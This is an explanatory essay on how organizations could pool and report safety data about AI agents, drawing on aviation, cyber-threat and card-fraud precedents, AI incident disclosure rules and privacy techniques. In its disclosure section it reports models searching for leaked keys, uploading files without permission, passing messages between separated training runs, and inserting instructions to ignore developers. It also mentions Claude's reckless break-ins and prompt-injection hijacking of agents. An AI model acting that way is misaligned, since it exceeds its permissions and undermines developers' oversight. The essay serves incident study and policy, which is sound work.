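On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, presented the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents. Several sources had contained evidence of the danger for years:

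| Record | What it counted near the airport | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | Close calls between helicopters and airplanes | 18 a year |
| Collision-avoidance systems | Automatic instructions to a crew to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
| Air traffic risk system | Helicopters and airplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Radar-based system | Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 a month |

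ASIAS could have used the 390 monthly encounters and the collision-avoidance data, but it wasn't actively monitoring either. The airline took part in ASIAS but couldn't access the two systems that measured distances between aircraft. The Army didn't take part at all. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. The main causes included a helicopter route that ran close to a runway approach.

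A baseline alone might not have helped, because the danger had become normal. Controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep their distance by eye, so close passes were common and permitted. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that 49% of helicopters on the route exceeded its altitude limits at least once, though this was forbidden. The FAA's software generated 874 reports of possible risks around the airport in three years, and reviewers classified none as a near midair collision. Homendy says those reviews were subjective and focused largely on whether anyone had broken a rule. A pool of agent data would also need people whose job is to ask whether normal behaviour is safe.

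The lack of an agreed definition of "too close" also made it hard to compare airports or follow a trend. The NTSB recommended an objective definition and a public database of close encounters. It also asked the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in such events, because helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off an airliner's collision warning. When one operator found out, it changed its procedures. AI agents need a similar arrangement, so that a website or courier can alert the agent's deployer.

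Pooling data is harder for agents than for airliners. Every flight takes off, cruises and lands, and aircraft of the same type obey the same physics at every airline. Two refund agents may have different tools and rules, and either may be running on a new model next month. ASIAS could start with a handful of airlines, all under one regulator, whereas a vast number of organizations deploy agents and there is no equivalent of the FAA. Agent data is easier to collect in one respect, because traces are digital from the start and need no special recorder.

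### Cyber-threat centres and card networks

Other industries have shared security data for decades. Banks, hospitals, power companies and others have centres that circulate warnings about cyberattacks. Card networks and specialist companies look for fraud across payments from many banks.

| Precedent | What members share | Who holds it | What protects contributors | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
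| ASIAS | Routine flight records and safety reports | MITRE | No punishment, identifying details removed | 19 safety enhancements, accidents prevented unknown |
| Cyber-threat centres | Malicious addresses, files and methods | Usually a non-profit body for each industry | Membership rules, labels that limit onward sharing | Useful warnings, attacks prevented hard to count |
| Shared card-fraud detection | Payments, and which ones proved fraudulent | A card network or specialist company | Contracts and security standards | Fraud losses measured against all payments |

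A threat centre would suit some agent incidents. If hidden instructions take over one shop's agent, the wording and the destination address could help every other shop block the same attack, because a malicious address is malicious everywhere. But normal behaviour depends on the agent's job, so 40 tool calls may be alarming for a refund agent and ordinary for a coding agent. Threat centres mostly share signs of attack, so members can't learn from them what normal looks like. Members may also be more willing to report an outside attacker than a mistake by their own agent.

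Legal protection for this kind of sharing can be temporary. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they shared threat information and removed personal details unrelated to the threat. The law lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived it the next month for only a short period. An exchange for agent data would be safer with protections that don't depend on repeated renewals.

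Card-fraud detection comes closer to a shared baseline because it covers ordinary payments as well as fraudulent ones. A detector can compare a purchase with the cardholder's history and with patterns across many banks, then score its fraud risk before the bank approves it. Cardholders' disputes then serve as labels that help the detector's owner learn how often it was right. The card network also records the total number of payments, so it can calculate the rate of reported fraud.

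Agents lack most of these conditions. A card payment has a few standard fields, such as the amount, merchant and time, while an agent's tool call could do almost anything. Every payment on a card passes through the card network, but no single company sees everything an agent does. Nobody receives a monthly statement of an agent's actions and disputes the wrong ones, as cardholders do with charges. The comparison with card payments works best for refunds, purchases and other actions where somebody eventually notices missing money.

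### What AI companies now disclose

On 16 September 2026, after the incident on the German wiki, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment (model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended), along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that searched public code for leaked access keys, uploaded files to public websites without asking, and used an internal software store to pass messages between training runs that were supposed to be separate.

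Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case, and the company's safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which often involve other organizations, take longer. Legal or security obligations can also delay the details, but OpenAI may issue an early notice.

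The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what qualifies. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership, but that isn't an outside check. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

The deadlines also don't guarantee quick news of an incident. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI may have discovered it late, and a target of six business days doesn't shorten the time before anyone notices an incident.

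Fast reports can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures than misalignment, partly because Claude had said it was in a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased and its actions reckless. It said the wish to disclose quickly had constrained the first analysis. Early notices are still useful if developers label them as provisional and correct them later. Anthropic plans to regularly publish findings about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it reports and when.

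### Why incident reports don't give rates

In one of OpenAI's reports, an unreleased model summarised its own work and added instructions to the summaries to ignore developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. The problem could be common if the model wrote 1,000 summaries in total, but very rare if it wrote 100 million.

Comparing companies by their number of reports is just as unreliable. Suppose one developer reports six incidents in 10 million runs and another reports three in a million. The second has half as many reports but five times the rate. A developer that searches more carefully will also find more incidents, so a rising count may mean better monitoring rather than worse behaviour.

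In the Washington figures, reports fell far short of measurements. The risk system recorded about 4,700 encounters a year, roughly 260 for each voluntary report from a pilot. Many of those encounters were probably not dangerous, so pilots may have had no reason to report them. But even automatic collision-avoidance instructions, which are much more serious, were ten times as frequent as the reports.

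Reports become more useful when developers also publish how many runs they searched and how, as Anthropic did for its four incidents.

### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet their legal duties. These took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The safety chapter applies to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, but not to a shop that uses such a model.

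The chapter's text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets deadlines that start when a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

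The developer then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must include the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and any related patterns the developer has detected, such as data on near misses, which the code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. They don't have to include the number of ordinary sessions, so regulators can't calculate a rate from the required information either.

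The reports go to regulators, not the public. Developers publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The law firm Latham & Watkins considers the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of the categories. OpenAI's framework could cover such cases, but only if OpenAI chooses to report them.

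California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also applies to developers, who must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 2027, the law provides for a yearly public summary of these reports without identifying details. Neither the EU code nor the California law requires deployers to share what their agents normally do, so for now any exchange of baselines would be voluntary.

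### Sharing less than the raw data

The simplest protection is a minimum group size, such as five shops per published figure. But readers can sometimes work out a hidden number by subtraction. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the "high" category is hidden, readers can tell that it contains one conversation. To prevent this, a trade association would have to hide a second category or round the figures. It should also check that no member dominates a group, because five contributors give little protection if one supplies 90% of the sessions.

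Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A method *M* for producing a statistic is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record and any set of results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*)

Changing one record can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, or about 2.7 times when ε = 1. The shop achieves this by adding random noise, and the amount depends on how much one record could change the answer. Suppose 200 of its 20,000 sessions exceed 12 tool calls. One session can change that count by at most one, so with ε = 1 a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published figure might be 199 or 202, which is just as useful as the exact count.

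The error in each statistic grows with the number of statistics released, because their values of ε add up. If the shop wants a total ε of 1 across 20 counts, each count gets 0.05, and its typical error grows to about 28 sessions. An error of that size is tolerable for a count of 200, but it makes the count useless for an event that happened twice.

Hiding a whole shop's data takes much more noise than hiding one session. Suppose 50 shops each report the share of their sessions above 12 tool calls, and the average is 1%. One shop's share could be anything from 0 to 100%, so it could move the average by up to two percentage points. Hiding that takes noise with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, far larger than the 1% the shops are trying to measure. If the association first caps every shop's share at 5%, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points and the average becomes usable. But the cap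 also conceals a shop where 30% of sessions are unusually long, which may be the shop with the problem most worth finding.

The association can also reduce how much data anyone needs to hold. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that analysts using an early version of ASIAS could query data spread across private and government servers. A trade association could likewise send the same question to 50 shops and collect only their counts. If the shops don't trust the association with individual counts, each pair can agree on a secret random number, which one shop adds to its count and the other subtracts from its own. The association can't work out any shop's count from the number it receives, but the random numbers cancel when it adds all 50 together, leaving the combined count. This protects honest shops' counts, but it also makes a false count from a dishonest shop harder to spot.

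Some questions can't be answered with counts alone. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude without seeing any conversations. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. Anthropic's software then sorted the answers into categories, dropped categories with too few conversations or users, and gave the researchers descriptions and totals. METR studied Claude Code over a period that included a new model's release, so that it could compare behaviour before and after. A provider could use the same design to prepare a notice of behaviour change.

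Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results. The team couldn't identify any users but did link one category to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. The test is reassuring about individual users but less informative about companies' agents, because the pilot excluded business accounts and all API traffic. A company's internal tools could be easier to recognize than one person's conversations.

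The researchers were free to publish unfavourable findings, but Anthropic chose the partners and had the final say over which data they received. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the categories it reviewed, and withdrew one set of Oxford's results because a badly worded question had probably made them misleading. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question requires one, so researchers should include an option such as "nothing notable". Without that option, using this method to count agents' failures would give a rate that is much too high.

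Investigating rare and serious incidents may require access to the traces themselves. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Both sides must agree to any extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.
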